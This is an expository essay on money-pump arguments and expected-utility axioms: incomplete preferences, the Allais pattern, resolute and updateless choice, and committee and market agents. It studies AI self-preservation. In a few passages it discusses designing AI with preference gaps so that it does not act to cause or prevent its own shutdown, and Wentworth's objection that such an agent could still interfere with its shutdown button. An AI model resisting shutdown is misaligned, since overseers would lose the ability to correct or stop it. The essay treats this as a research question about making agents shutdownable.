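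Gustafsson makes the agent's loss unavoidable by adding a principle of precaution. Roughly, an agent should stay out of a situation in which it could permissibly make itself worse off, if entering can't make it better off. With this addition, Gustafsson considers his argument for completeness compelling. But an agent that can rely on itself to keep the album doesn't need to avoid the second offer, so the principle seems to penalise it for a mistake it won't make.

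### Thornley's policy

Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences should never choose an option it considers strictly worse than one it has already turned down. In the pump, the agent may still swap the egg (A) for the album, but it will then keep the album rather than take A−, because it has already turned down A. The same policy blocks every money pump for completeness, because each one works by leading the agent to something worse than an option it turned down earlier.

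Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows what choices are coming. The policy would be much less attractive if it did. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy conflicts with the agent's preferences only if it rules out the option the agent prefers, say Y, and leaves Z. It rules out Y because the agent prefers X to Y. The agent also prefers Y to Z, so by transitivity it prefers X to Z. Both remaining options are therefore worse than X. An agent that knew what was coming would have seen this and kept X, so it would never have had to choose between Y and Z.

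The argument extends to longer series of offers. Suppose the agent can still reach some option W that is not worse than anything it has turned down. Any option it prefers to W also meets this condition, because if that option were worse than something the agent had turned down, then by transitivity W would be too. With finitely many options, the agent can therefore always aim for one that the policy allows and that is not worse than anything else it can still reach.

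The proof needs three assumptions.

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z but the agent had a gap between X and Z, the policy could rule out Y and leave it with Z, which it likes less.
- The agent knows in advance what it will be offered. Otherwise it might turn down X for the sake of Y and then find that Y has gone and everything left is worse than X.
- The agent has foresight.

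The strongest money-pump arguments against cyclic preferences also rely on the last two assumptions, again so that nobody can blame a loss on ignorance or poor planning.

The policy is compatible with Gustafsson's separability assumption, even though it depends on what the agent did earlier. At the second offer, taking A− and keeping B are both permissible when only future prospects are considered, and the policy just determines which of them the agent does. The agent does have to remember what it has turned down, which could become burdensome over a long life.

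### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky objected that a trader can use gaps in an agent's preferences to complete a cycle of trades. When the agent can't compare two goods, the trader can swap them in whichever direction is useful, because the agent has no preference that would make it refuse. This is true of an agent that accepts any swap unless it prefers what it already has. Thornley's agent refuses the swap that would complete the cycle, because that swap would leave it with something worse than it had before.

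Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied with this. He said nobody can exploit a rock, because a rock wants nothing, and asked for a concrete example of something that steers the future effectively and avoids dominated strategies but can't be viewed as a maximiser. Thornley answered that a rock isn't an example of incomplete preferences, because we can represent it as indifferent between everything.

Yudkowsky's fruit trader, Alice, is a better test. She starts with eight apples and one orange and is offered three swaps in turn: her eight apples for two oranges, then an orange for two apples, then an orange for three apples. Suppose she knows these offers in advance, follows Thornley's policy, and prefers one basket to another only if it has more of one fruit and no less of the other. Depending on which offers she accepts, she can reach seven baskets. Three of these are dominated: five apples and one orange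 (she could have kept eight and one), ten apples (she could have had eleven), and two of each (she could have had three apples and two oranges). Under the policy she avoids all three, so she will end up with eight apples and one orange, eleven apples, three oranges, or three apples and two oranges.

She manages this without any exchange rate between apples and oranges. If she finishes with three apples and two oranges, no fixed rate fits her choice. That basket is at least as good as eight apples and one orange only if an orange is worth at least five apples, and at least as good as three oranges only if an orange is worth at most three apples. But a preference for mixed baskets could explain her choice, so Yudkowsky could still say that she seems to be maximising something.

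The result also depends on the offers being all or nothing. If Alice could accept half of the first offer, she could get four apples and two oranges, which is better than three and two. If she could accept any fraction of each offer, every undominated basket would be consistent with some exchange rate. But that rate could differ from one day to the next, because her preferences don't fix it.

### Whether the policy fills the gaps

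Some AI researchers want agents to be unable to compare some options. Thornley hopes that an agent with no preference between shutting down earlier and later would not spend resources on causing or preventing its own shutdown. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI tools with locally coherent preferences that no utility function represents. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that machines that learn from people need to allow for options people can't compare, because someone who has to choose between such options may choose differently next time and so look irrational.

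These proposals work only if the gaps last, and one objection to Thornley is that his policy removes them. An agent that reliably keeps the album when someone offers it A− seems to have come to prefer the album to A−. Thornley accepts this if preferring one thing to another just means reliably choosing the first. He suggests that a preference should involve more, such as taking opportunities to make the preferred outcome more likely.

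An agent that prefers the album to A− also behaves differently from Thornley's agent, however we define preference. Suppose each agent has the album, has never had the egg, and is offered A− in exchange. The agent that prefers the album will always refuse. Thornley's agent may accept, because it hasn't turned down anything better than A−. In the pump, it refused because it had already turned down something better.

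One critic suggested exploiting this with lotteries. At the second offer, the trader replaces A− and B with two different mixtures of them. If the agent picks a mixture with a 90% chance of A− and a 10% chance of B, it will probably end up paying a dollar for its own egg. But the agent could have decided at random whether to accept the first offer. That could have given it the same 10% chance of the album, and in nearly all other cases it would have kept the egg without paying. So the policy can block this pump too, provided it applies to randomised plans as well as to single options.

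Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops the idea into a formal rule for choosing between whole plans. The rule builds on Strong Maximality, which Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposed for single choices. The agent first removes every option that is strictly worse than some other option. It then removes any option it regards as exactly as good as one already removed, and repeats this step until there is nothing more to remove. For example, if X ≻ Y and Y ∼ Z, but the agent has a gap between X and Z, it removes Y and then Z, leaving only X.

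Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, permits the agent to follow a plan if the plan meets two conditions:

- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans still available; and
- (b) it was not strictly worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point.

At the second offer in the pump, keeping the album and taking A− both meet condition (a), but taking A− fails condition (b) because the agent could have kept A, which it prefers to A−. Condition (b) only selects among plans that are already acceptable, so it never makes the agent choose against its preferences.

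The rule works under a weaker assumption than Thornley's. It requires that no chain of "at least as good as" comparisons lead from an option back to itself through a strict preference, so preferences don't have to be transitive. Petersen proves that an agent of this kind that knows the possible series of offers will never follow a plan that is strictly worse than another it could have followed. A similar result holds when chance events affect what happens. Bradley's rule alone would not guarantee that an agent that reasons backward from the last choice avoids such plans.

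Petersen then asks whether following the rule gradually makes the agent behave as if its preferences were complete, which would be a problem for anyone relying on the gaps. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each equally far away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred the hay, since it could equally well have set off towards the water. For Petersen, what matters is which plans were permissible at the start. When the agent knows what choices lie ahead, following the rule doesn't reduce the number of permissible plans.

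Wentworth replied that this only moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan. From then on, the agent behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. It could still interfere with its shutdown button, even though it might have picked a different plan.

In response, Petersen considers an agent that takes the album when offered a choice of the egg, the egg plus a dollar, or the album. It can't strictly prefer the album to the egg plus a dollar, because another time it might take the egg and the dollar. It can't be indifferent between them either, because it would then always take the album over the plain egg, and it doesn't. This shows that the agent's preferences did not start out complete. But an agent that we run only once makes its initial choice only once, and after that it behaves as Wentworth describes. Petersen agrees that having several permissible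 plans is not enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and says that Thornley's proposal adds requirements on how the agent chooses.

An agent with many gaps could behave quite differently from one that maximises expected utility and still avoid dominated strategies. Thornley grants that an agent with a single gap might differ only trivially from an expected utility maximiser.

### Offers the agent does not expect

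Real agents often face options they never considered. Suppose the agent swaps the egg for the album, expecting no further trades, and a trader then offers it A−. An extended version of Petersen's rule makes the agent refuse, even though it cannot compare A− with the album. It must now keep the album, whereas previously it could have chosen either. Petersen calls this trammelling, and it could happen many times over a long life.

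*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves limits on trammelling. If the surprises only rearrange options the agent already knew about, there is no trammelling. If new options appear, suppose all the options can be sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. Then the agent can always choose the best member of any class. For instance, if eggs with various sums of money form one class and albums with various sums form another, the agent can always choose either the best egg bundle or the best album bundle.

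The original example may not fit this pattern. If the egg plus $100,000 is better than the album, the agent can compare the egg plus $100,000 with both the plain egg and the album, but still can't compare the plain egg with the album. The options then can't be sorted into classes, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Many ordinary pairs of options that an agent can't compare are probably like this, because adding enough money to one would make it better than the other.

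Thornley later became less confident that it is reasonable to assume advanced AI will know its offers in advance. The case that prompted this involves an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. It can have A or C for free, and it takes C. A trader then offers it B for C and a penny, and afterwards A for B and another penny. The agent accepts both offers, so it pays two pennies for A, which it could have had for free. If it had known about the offers, it would have taken A at the start. It would even have paid one penny for A at the start, to avoid paying two later. Thornley called such behaviour irrational, though not dominated. He conceded that the pump seems to work on an agent that doesn't know about the offers, and that there may therefore be reason to expect advanced AI to have transitive preferences.

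This concession does limited damage to Thornley's case against completeness, because the agent gets into trouble through its intransitive strict preferences. His policy can't rescue it without making it refuse B, which it prefers to C. If its strict preferences were transitive, it could respond to most surprises by refusing anything worse than what it had turned down, and it would be stuck only if only such options remained. An agent with complete preferences can get stuck in the same way if it was indifferent between two options and the one it took turns out to lead to a bad outcome.

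### A dominance argument without a pump

Another argument against incomplete preferences involves no trades or losses. It concerns whether gaps in preferences are defensible at all, so it has little bearing on whether competition would remove them from capable agents.

In a puzzle that the philosopher Caspar Hare made well known, a coin toss decides which of two boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. The left-hand box seems clearly better, since it offers the same chances of the same prizes plus a dollar. Yet however the coin landed, you don't prefer what is in the left-hand box to what is in the other, because you cannot compare the egg plus a dollar with the album, or the album plus a dollar with the egg. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that you should prefer the left-hand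 box. If they are right, people with these gaps in their preferences can keep them, but must give up the tempting principle that they may choose either of two gambles when they know that neither will turn out better than the other.

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, make the problem harder by using a weaker principle, Negative Dominance. Under this principle, one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one possible outcome of the other. The boxes are consistent with it, because the egg plus a dollar is better than the egg. The paper's argument concerns which outcomes are better rather than what an agent prefers, but it has the same structure.

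Suppose that life as an artist and life as a banker are incomparable, and remain so if the artist's life improves slightly. A fair coin toss decides the lives of two people.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | The first person is an artist and the second a banker | The first person is a banker and the second an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both are artists, with slightly improved lives | Both are bankers |

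Each person has an even chance of being an artist or a banker in both lotteries, but the artist's life is slightly better in Lottery 2. So Lottery 2 is better for each of them, which seems to make it better overall. But neither outcome of Lottery 2 is better than either outcome of Lottery 1, because each comparison involves swapping an artist's life for a banker's or the reverse. By Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 is therefore not better. If we accept both principles, along with some modest background assumptions, the two lives can't be incomparable.

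Tarsney and colleagues find both principles attractive, but they think the most natural way to defend incomparability is to give up Negative Dominance. The example of the cocoa drinker shows how someone could do this. The drinker's gap corresponded to a range of possible utilities, and they preferred an option when it was better for every number in the range. Similarly, we can consider every reasonable way of ranking the two lives. If the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, then two improved artists are better than one artist and one banker. If the banker's life is better, then two bankers are better than one of each. So for every ranking, Lottery 2 has an outcome that is better than both outcomes of Lottery 1, but which outcome this is depends on the ranking. A weaker version of Negative Dominance requires only this, and Tarsney and colleagues conjecture that it is compatible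 with their other assumptions when the number of outcomes is finite. They also show that, when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the original principle can conflict with the principle about what is better for each person even if every outcome is comparable. At least one of the two principles therefore has exceptions, whether or not gaps exist.

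## Axioms about risk, and agents that stick to a plan

An agent could rank all sure outcomes consistently and still have no utility function because of how it treats risk. The independence and continuity axioms rule this out. Independence is the more important of the two, and the one ordinary people most famously violate.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices between lotteries. In the usual dollar version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prize depends on the number.

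| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| L4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because they would rather have a guaranteed million than risk getting nothing. They also prefer L4 to L3, because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize.

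No utility function fits both preferences. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $5 million at 1, and let m be the utility of $1 million. Preferring L1 to L2 requires m > 0.1 + 0.89m, or 0.11m > 0.1, but preferring L4 to L3 requires 0.11m < 0.1.

The last column of the table shows how this pattern conflicts with independence. Within each pair, the two lotteries give the same prize on tickets 12 to 100. If you cover that column, both pairs offer the same choice between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. By independence, someone who prefers the sure million must choose L1 and L3, and someone who prefers the gamble must choose L2 and L4. Given the other axioms, someone who is indifferent between the sure million and the gamble must also be indifferent within each pair.

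A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* distinguishes three responses. We can reject expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the preferences fit the theory. Thornley favours redescription. Getting nothing may be more disappointing when you had a 99% chance of at least a million, and getting nothing with that extra disappointment is a different outcome from getting nothing without it. A reader of the 2026 essay *On The Independence Axiom* proposed testing this explanation by giving the money to a charity and never telling the chooser what the charity received. If the pattern persisted, disappointment couldn't explain it.

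### Disliking risk to money, and disliking risk itself

An expected utility maximiser can be cautious with money. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the agent will turn down many bets that would make money on average. But this kind of caution can't produce the Allais pattern. Suppose $0 has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility 2. Then L2 beats L1 by 1.09 to 1, and L4 beats L3 by 0.2 to 0.11. If the utility of $5 million is only 1.05, L1 beats L2 by 1 to 0.995, but L3 also beats L4, by 0.11 to 0.105. Both preferences switch when the utility of $5 million is 1.1.

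Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, defends a theory that allows a second kind of caution. We can calculate expected utility by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and then adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak's agent first puts these probabilities through a risk function r. If the outcomes have utilities u₁ to uₙ, from worst to best, the lottery's risk-weighted expected utility is

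u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, L1 then scores 1, and L2 scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. L3 scores 0.11² = 0.0121, and L4 scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. This is the Allais pattern. The utility function describes how much the agent values each prize, and the risk function describes how it feels about the spread of possible results.

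Buchak thinks this attitude is rational, partly because people stand by it. She cites a 1968 study in which Kenneth MacCrimmon asked people to choose between the Allais gambles and then to pick the more logical of two written justifications. In one experiment, 40% made the Allais choices but 80% picked the reasoning in favour of them. In a second experiment, with a less numerical presentation, about 40% again made the Allais choices and 50% picked the reasoning in favour of them. People also tend to keep these preferences, unlike intransitive ones, after hearing the case against them. This is some evidence of what people care about, though they could all be making the same mistake.

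Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that Buchak's theory doesn't explain the pattern very well. They treat a million dollars as itself a gamble, because a life with the money could still go well or badly. When they replace each prize with a bell curve of possible utilities, with a standard deviation of 0.2, L2 scores 0.900 and L1 scores 0.887, so the agent no longer prefers the "safe" option. They add that an agent with r(p) = p² is already very cautious, since it would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. Buchak replies that people take the thought experiment at face value and treat the million as simply good. If that is a mistake, she argues, they are misapplying a reasonable way of thinking about risk. She also finds that the pattern can return if the million mostly removes the worst possibilities instead of shifting the whole bell curve.

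### Paying before the toss and after it

The money pump is easier to follow with a simpler violation of independence, which Gustafsson also discusses. Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each.

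A coin is weighted to land heads two times in three. The agent holds a safe ticket, which pays $1 million on heads and nothing on tails. A trader offers, for a $100 fee, to replace it with a risky ticket, which gives an even chance of $3 million on heads and nothing on tails. Before the toss, the risky ticket amounts to a one-in-three chance of $3 million. The agent prefers that to the safe ticket's two-in-three chance of $1 million, so it pays the fee.

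If the coin lands tails, the agent gets nothing and has lost $100. If it lands heads, the agent has an even chance of $3 million. For another $100, the trader offers to replace that chance with a sure $1 million. The agent now prefers the sure money, so it pays again. It ends up with the $1 million its original ticket would have paid, minus $200. However the coin lands, the agent would have done better to refuse both offers.

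An agent with foresight would refuse the first offer, because it knows it would swap back on heads. But a trader can still exploit this agent with a different series of offers. The agent starts with the risky ticket and knows that, on heads, the trader will offer to swap its even chance of $3 million for $1 million at no charge. Before the toss, the trader offers to cancel that swap for $100. The agent foresees that it would accept the swap, which would turn its risky ticket into the safe one. It prefers the risky ticket less $100 to the safe ticket, so it pays, although it could have kept the risky ticket for nothing by refusing both offers. As in the upfront pump against cyclic preferences, the agent pays to prevent its own later choice.

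Gustafsson has another money pump that uses only the two Allais preferences. A fair coin decides whether the agent gets L2 or L3. After the toss, the trader offers to replace L2 with L1, or L3 with L4, for $200, and the agent accepts either way. But a fair coin toss between L2 and L3 gives a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, and so does one between L1 and L4. The agent therefore pays $200 for the same chances it already had. If the trader offers beforehand to cancel the later swap for $100, an agent with foresight will pay that instead.

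### Branches that can no longer occur

Like the upfront pump, all these pumps assume separability, meaning that only the outcomes an agent can still reach matter to its choice. Once the weighted coin has landed heads, the agent can no longer reach the tails branch, so it ignores that branch and compares the sure million with the even chance of $3 million. Before the toss, the risky ticket seemed better because of the chance of tails.

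Decision theorists often call this assumption consequentialism, though it is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it ignores branches it can no longer reach and always carries out its plans. *On The Independence Axiom* points out that an agent could carry out all its plans and still violate independence if it takes those branches into account.

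In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen described a resolute chooser, an agent that considers the whole series of choices at the start, picks the plan it likes best, and carries it out without reconsidering. If it starts with the risky ticket, it refuses to pay the $100. If the coin lands heads, it also refuses the million, because it planned to keep the even chance of $3 million. It therefore gets the lottery it wanted without paying anything.

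Buchak also answers the charge that such agents can be exploited by arguing that they should evaluate whole plans. Her example is Jacob, who values money in proportion to its amount and has the risk function r(p) = p². One bookmaker will sell him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 occurs. Another will then pay him 50 cents to take the other side of the same bet. Considered separately, the first bet is worth only 9 cents to Jacob, and he would want at least 51 cents to take on the second, so he would refuse both and miss a certain profit of 40 cents. He takes both bets if he compares whole plans instead.

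Jacob needs only foresight and doesn't have to be resolute. Once he has bought the first bet, he wants the second deal anyway, because it turns a gamble into a sure profit. The agent with the risky ticket has a harder task, because after the coin lands heads it has to turn down something it would now rather have.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first wrote up in 2009, also rejects separability. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which specifies what to do after each possible observation, and judges policies by how well they do across all the possibilities it started with. When it faces a choice, it works out which policy would have been best and follows it, so it doesn't need to have made a plan beforehand.

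For example, suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that sees tails and considers only what can still happen keeps its $100. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average.

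The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant thinks this undermines utility theory altogether. In a 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes at length, he says that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that agents stop caring about possible worlds once they learn those worlds are not actual. But the agent in the example rejects separability and still satisfies independence when it chooses between policies, because it ranks them by their expected payoff. Garrabrant's point does show that an agent without separability could violate independence and still have a way to avoid the pump.

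### Gustafsson's objections to resoluteness

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops seeming plausible once someone explains how it works. If the agent still prefers the million when the coin lands heads, then turning it down means choosing against its own preference, which he considers irrational. The agent had a good reason to adopt the plan before the toss, but following it no longer gets the agent what it wants.

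Perhaps adopting the plan changed the agent's preferences, so that it no longer wants the million. In that case, it has escaped exploitation by giving up the preferences that exposed it. In Gustafsson's words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". Or perhaps the plan makes it impossible for the agent to deviate, as the ropes did for Odysseus when he had himself tied to the mast. But tying oneself to a mast is an option that the original series of offers didn't include. If we add it, we can also suppose that it costs too much for the agent to take it.

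The agent might instead care about keeping to its plan, and so regard "a million, having abandoned my plan" as worse than "a million". Gustafsson answers that a past decision gives you no reason to stick to it once your reasons for making it are gone. He thinks caring about having been exploited is no better, because by then the chance to avoid paying is a sunk cost.

One answer, given in *On The Independence Axiom*, is that a resolute agent's preferences are about whole courses of events. It never had a separate preference about what to do if the coin lands heads, so when that happens it neither changes its preferences nor acts against them. The essay illustrates this with an investor who wants the fastest long-run growth in wealth and sticks to the betting strategy that achieves it. This is a poor example, as several readers pointed out, because an agent that maximises expected utility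 can stick to a strategy just as well. When bets multiply the investor's wealth, maximising the expected logarithm of wealth recommends the same strategy and satisfies independence. But the answer doesn't depend on this example.

It depends on whether an agent can reasonably care about what might have happened. Bradley and Stefánsson argue in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that this can be reasonable when the agent cares about chances themselves. Suppose you have one indivisible good to give to Robbie or Bobbie, who deserve it equally. You might prefer tossing a coin to giving it directly to either. If the coin favours Bobbie, you can give him the good without wanting to toss again, because Robbie has had his chance. Gustafsson accepts this preference in a similar case, where a mother has one treat and two children, but says that a child getting the treat fairly is a different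 outcome from a child getting it unfairly. It is much harder to find such a difference with the weighted coin, because someone who wins a million after a toss that might have gone badly has the same million as someone who faced no toss.

One can also answer, as Ahmed does for agents with cyclic preferences, that the agent doesn't get exploited, whether or not it is irrational. An agent that lacks resoluteness also has a reason to acquire it. Before the toss, it would rather be an agent that will refuse the million on heads than pay the trader $100, so it would pay anything less than $100 to become one. Gustafsson can fairly reply that this option, too, is missing from the original series of offers, but a machine that can rewrite its own code may well have it.

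### A whole plan and its separate steps

To avoid being exploited in a known series of offers, an agent must never carry out a plan that leaves it worse off than another available plan however events turn out. It can do this by ranking whole plans and carrying out the highest-ranked one, as long as it always ranks a plan above any other that pays less in every case. Buchak's rule ranks plans this way. The ranking doesn't have to satisfy independence, and some steps in the best plan may look like mistakes to someone who considers only what can still happen.

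Independence follows only if the agent must also make the best forward-looking choice at every step. An agent may have reasons besides avoiding exploitation to choose this way. For example, it is simpler, because the agent can forget the gambles it has already won or lost. The prospect of exploitation therefore gives an agent that violates independence a reason to change either its attitude to risk or the way it carries out plans. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* suggests that real economies may violate independence and still get better at optimising.

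Thornley's policy for agents with incomplete preferences can't help here. It only settles choices when the agent prefers neither option, and this agent prefers the million once the coin has landed heads.

Surprises are a problem for resolute agents too. Suppose the agent in the first pump pays for the risky ticket without knowing that the trader will offer it a million on heads, so its plan doesn't cover the offer. An updateless agent can still ask what it would have decided before the toss if it had thought of this possibility, and refuse on that basis. But then any choice might depend on gambles from long ago that could have gone differently, and the agent would need a way to remember them or a reason to stop looking further back.

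### Continuity and very small risks

The money pump for continuity fails in a more basic way, because even a forward-looking agent doesn't face a guaranteed loss. Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers two candy bars (A) to one (B), and prefers either to sudden death (C), but won't accept any risk of death to get a second bar. For every probability p below 1, this person prefers B to a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, which violates continuity.

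They do want the second candy bar, so they should be willing to pay some small sum for it, say a penny. Let A− be two candy bars less a penny. Then A− ≻ B, and B ≻ pA + (1−p)C for every p below 1. By transitivity, A− ≻ pA + (1−p)C for every p below 1.

Suppose this person holds the lottery pA + (1−p)C, and a trader offers to remove the risk of death for a penny. The person will pay the penny whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a trillion, even though the benefit shrinks towards nothing as the risk falls.

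But in the very unlikely case where the lottery would have killed the agent, paying leaves them far better off. The loss is therefore not guaranteed, so Gustafsson describes his argument as almost a money-pump argument. To complete it, he needs the further principle that it is irrational to pay a fixed sum when the chance of getting anything for it can be as small as you like. He concedes that this may be less plausible than the principle behind the other pumps, and that someone who regards one outcome as infinitely worse than another could have a reason to pay.

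An agent can violate continuity, satisfy the other three axioms, and never face a certain loss. For example, it can minimise the probability of the worst possible outcome, break ties by minimising the probability of the next worst, and so on. In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) extends Buchak's theory to cover some related preferences, including those of agents that judge a lottery by its worst possible outcome.

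An agent that would pay anything to reduce the chance of one terrible outcome isn't easy for traders to exploit either. It should spend its money wherever that reduces the chance most, which is unlikely to be on a stranger's offer of protection against a one-in-a-trillion risk. In practice, such an agent might also look much like an expected utility maximiser. If nearly every choice it makes slightly changes the chance of the terrible outcome, it will nearly always minimise that chance. An expected utility maximiser that assigns 0 to the terrible outcome and 1 to everything else would make the same choices.

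### Infinitely many outcomes, infinitely many offers

If being exploitable makes preferences irrational, some agents that maximise expected utility may be irrational too. One such case is an agent with unbounded utility, for whom every outcome has an alternative at least twice as good. A lottery could give this agent a 1/2 chance of utility 2, a 1/4 chance of utility 4, a 1/8 chance of utility 8, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the lottery's expected utility, which is therefore infinite even though the utility of every result is finite.

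The philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs use such lotteries to argue against unbounded utility. Suppose an agent holds one, and a trader will reveal the result and then offer a fresh copy of the lottery in exchange for the result and $100. Every possible result has finite value, so the agent will accept the trade. If it foresees this, it will pay $50 beforehand not to learn the result, since the original lottery less $50 is better than an identical lottery less $100. It could have kept the original lottery without paying anything by hearing the result and then refusing to trade. Gustafsson restricts his arguments for the axioms to lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, so they don't cover this case. An agent whose utilities have an upper and a lower limit will never value a lottery infinitely, so it avoids this pump.

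Another case needs only the assumption that more money is always better. A trader makes an endless series of offers, each adding to the agent's money. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has gained. Each offer looks worth accepting, but an agent that accepts them all must give back all its gains and pay a fee. Critics conclude that money-pump arguments prove too much, because this agent can be made to lose money even though nothing seems wrong with its preferences.

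Gustafsson answers that these preferences don't require the agent to accept every offer. If they did, an agent with foresight would know at the first offer that accepting it leads to accepting all the others and paying the fee. It would do better to refuse the first offer, which contradicts the requirement to accept them all. To show that accepting every offer isn't even permissible, he adds a principle similar to the one in his argument for completeness. It says that an agent shouldn't choose an option if that option might permissibly lead to something worse than anything the alternative could permissibly lead to.

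This protects the agent from paying the fee, but it doesn't settle when the agent should stop. However many offers it has accepted, one more would have been better. Every agent in this case must miss out on some gain, so Gustafsson counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality, not the failure to take a sure gain. He tentatively suggests walking away at the start with nothing. The agent could plan to stop after a thousand offers, but he thinks it would have no reason to respect such an arbitrary number on reaching it. A resolute agent with that plan would stop at a thousand anyway and keep the money.

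## Markets, committees and minds made of parts

A group can lack a utility function even when every member has one. Such a group can also be hard to exploit. Some people think markets are like this, and perhaps human minds too.

### A committee with two vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) imagines a two-member committee that shares a pizza. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, the other only about getting mushrooms. Either member can veto swapping the pizza for another, and does so whenever the swap would make them worse off.

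| Current pizza | Swaps the committee accepts | Swaps it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | Pepperoni, mushroom, or both toppings | None |
| Pepperoni | Both toppings | Cheese or mushroom (the first member objects) |
| Mushroom | Both toppings | Cheese or pepperoni (the second member objects) |
| Both toppings | None | All the others |

The committee has a preferential gap between pepperoni and mushroom, because even a dollar off a pepperoni pizza would not persuade the second member to give up the mushrooms. So no utility function over pizzas fits the committee's choices.

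The committee's final choice depends on where it starts and which offer it hears first. Suppose the pizzeria won't put both pepperoni and mushroom on one pizza. If the committee has plain cheese, it will switch to whichever topping it is offered first and keep it for good.

Even so, nobody can take the committee's money by trading it back to its original pizza. Each swap it accepts leaves both members at least as well off as before, so any series of swaps does too. If the committee ended up with its original pizza and less money, whichever member paid would be worse off and would have objected to one of the swaps.

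Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences over finitely many options, even preferences with gaps, as long as they contain no cycles. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members needed. It is two for the pizzas and one for an agent with complete preferences. He suggests that humans behave roughly like a committee of competing wants. But his result shows only that a committee could have made the same choices. A mind with gaps in its preferences need not be made of competing parts, just as a coherent agent need not contain a utility function.

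The result also depends on the vetoes. Suppose three people instead decide by majority vote, and they rank three pizzas in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences run in a circle even though each voter's are coherent.

Adding up everyone's interests can also make a group inconsistent. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, the economists Jackson and Yariv study groups whose members consume the same things but discount the future at different rates. They prove that any efficient way of combining the members' utilities is inconsistent over time unless it makes one member a dictator. Suppose each year of delay multiplies a benefit's value by 0.9 for one member and 0.5 for the other, and the group averages their valuations. It will choose 10 units of benefit now over 13 in a year, which are worth only 0.7 × 13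 = 9.1. But it prefers 13 units in eleven years to 10 in ten years, because the impatient member hardly cares about either. In the tenth year it will switch to the 10 units, because it will then be choosing between 10 now and 13 in a year.

### Why a market may have no utility function

Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where each trader can refuse any deal that would leave them worse off. A much smaller market might have two traders, Petra and Milo. Petra mainly wants peppers, and her utility from holding p peppers and m mushrooms is 2 ln p + ln m. Milo mainly wants mushrooms, and his utility from the same holdings would be ln p + 2 ln m. Together they hold 30 peppers and 30 mushrooms.

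A mushroom will sell for two thirds of a pepper if Petra owns 80% of the wealth, and for one and a half peppers if Milo does. If an outsider offers to trade a few peppers and mushrooms one for one, in either direction, the market will give up mushrooms for peppers when Petra is richer and peppers for mushrooms when Milo is, although its total holdings are the same in both cases. No utility function over those holdings can predict both trades. The distribution of wealth acts as a hidden variable, which the traders will not change voluntarily.

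In economics, a representative agent is a single agent whose preferences could stand in for everyone's. Jackson and Yariv (2019), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, look for one whose preferences over totals match a weighted average of the members' utilities. Such an agent exists only under strong restrictions. One is that each person's utility must be linear in what they receive, so that the tenth mushroom is worth as much as the first. This rules out logarithmic utilities like Petra's and Milo's, and most others that economists commonly use.

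A market can behave like a single consumer, but its behavior may be a poor guide to what its members want. Jerison (2023) shows that this imaginary consumer may prefer one situation to another when all the actual consumers prefer the second.

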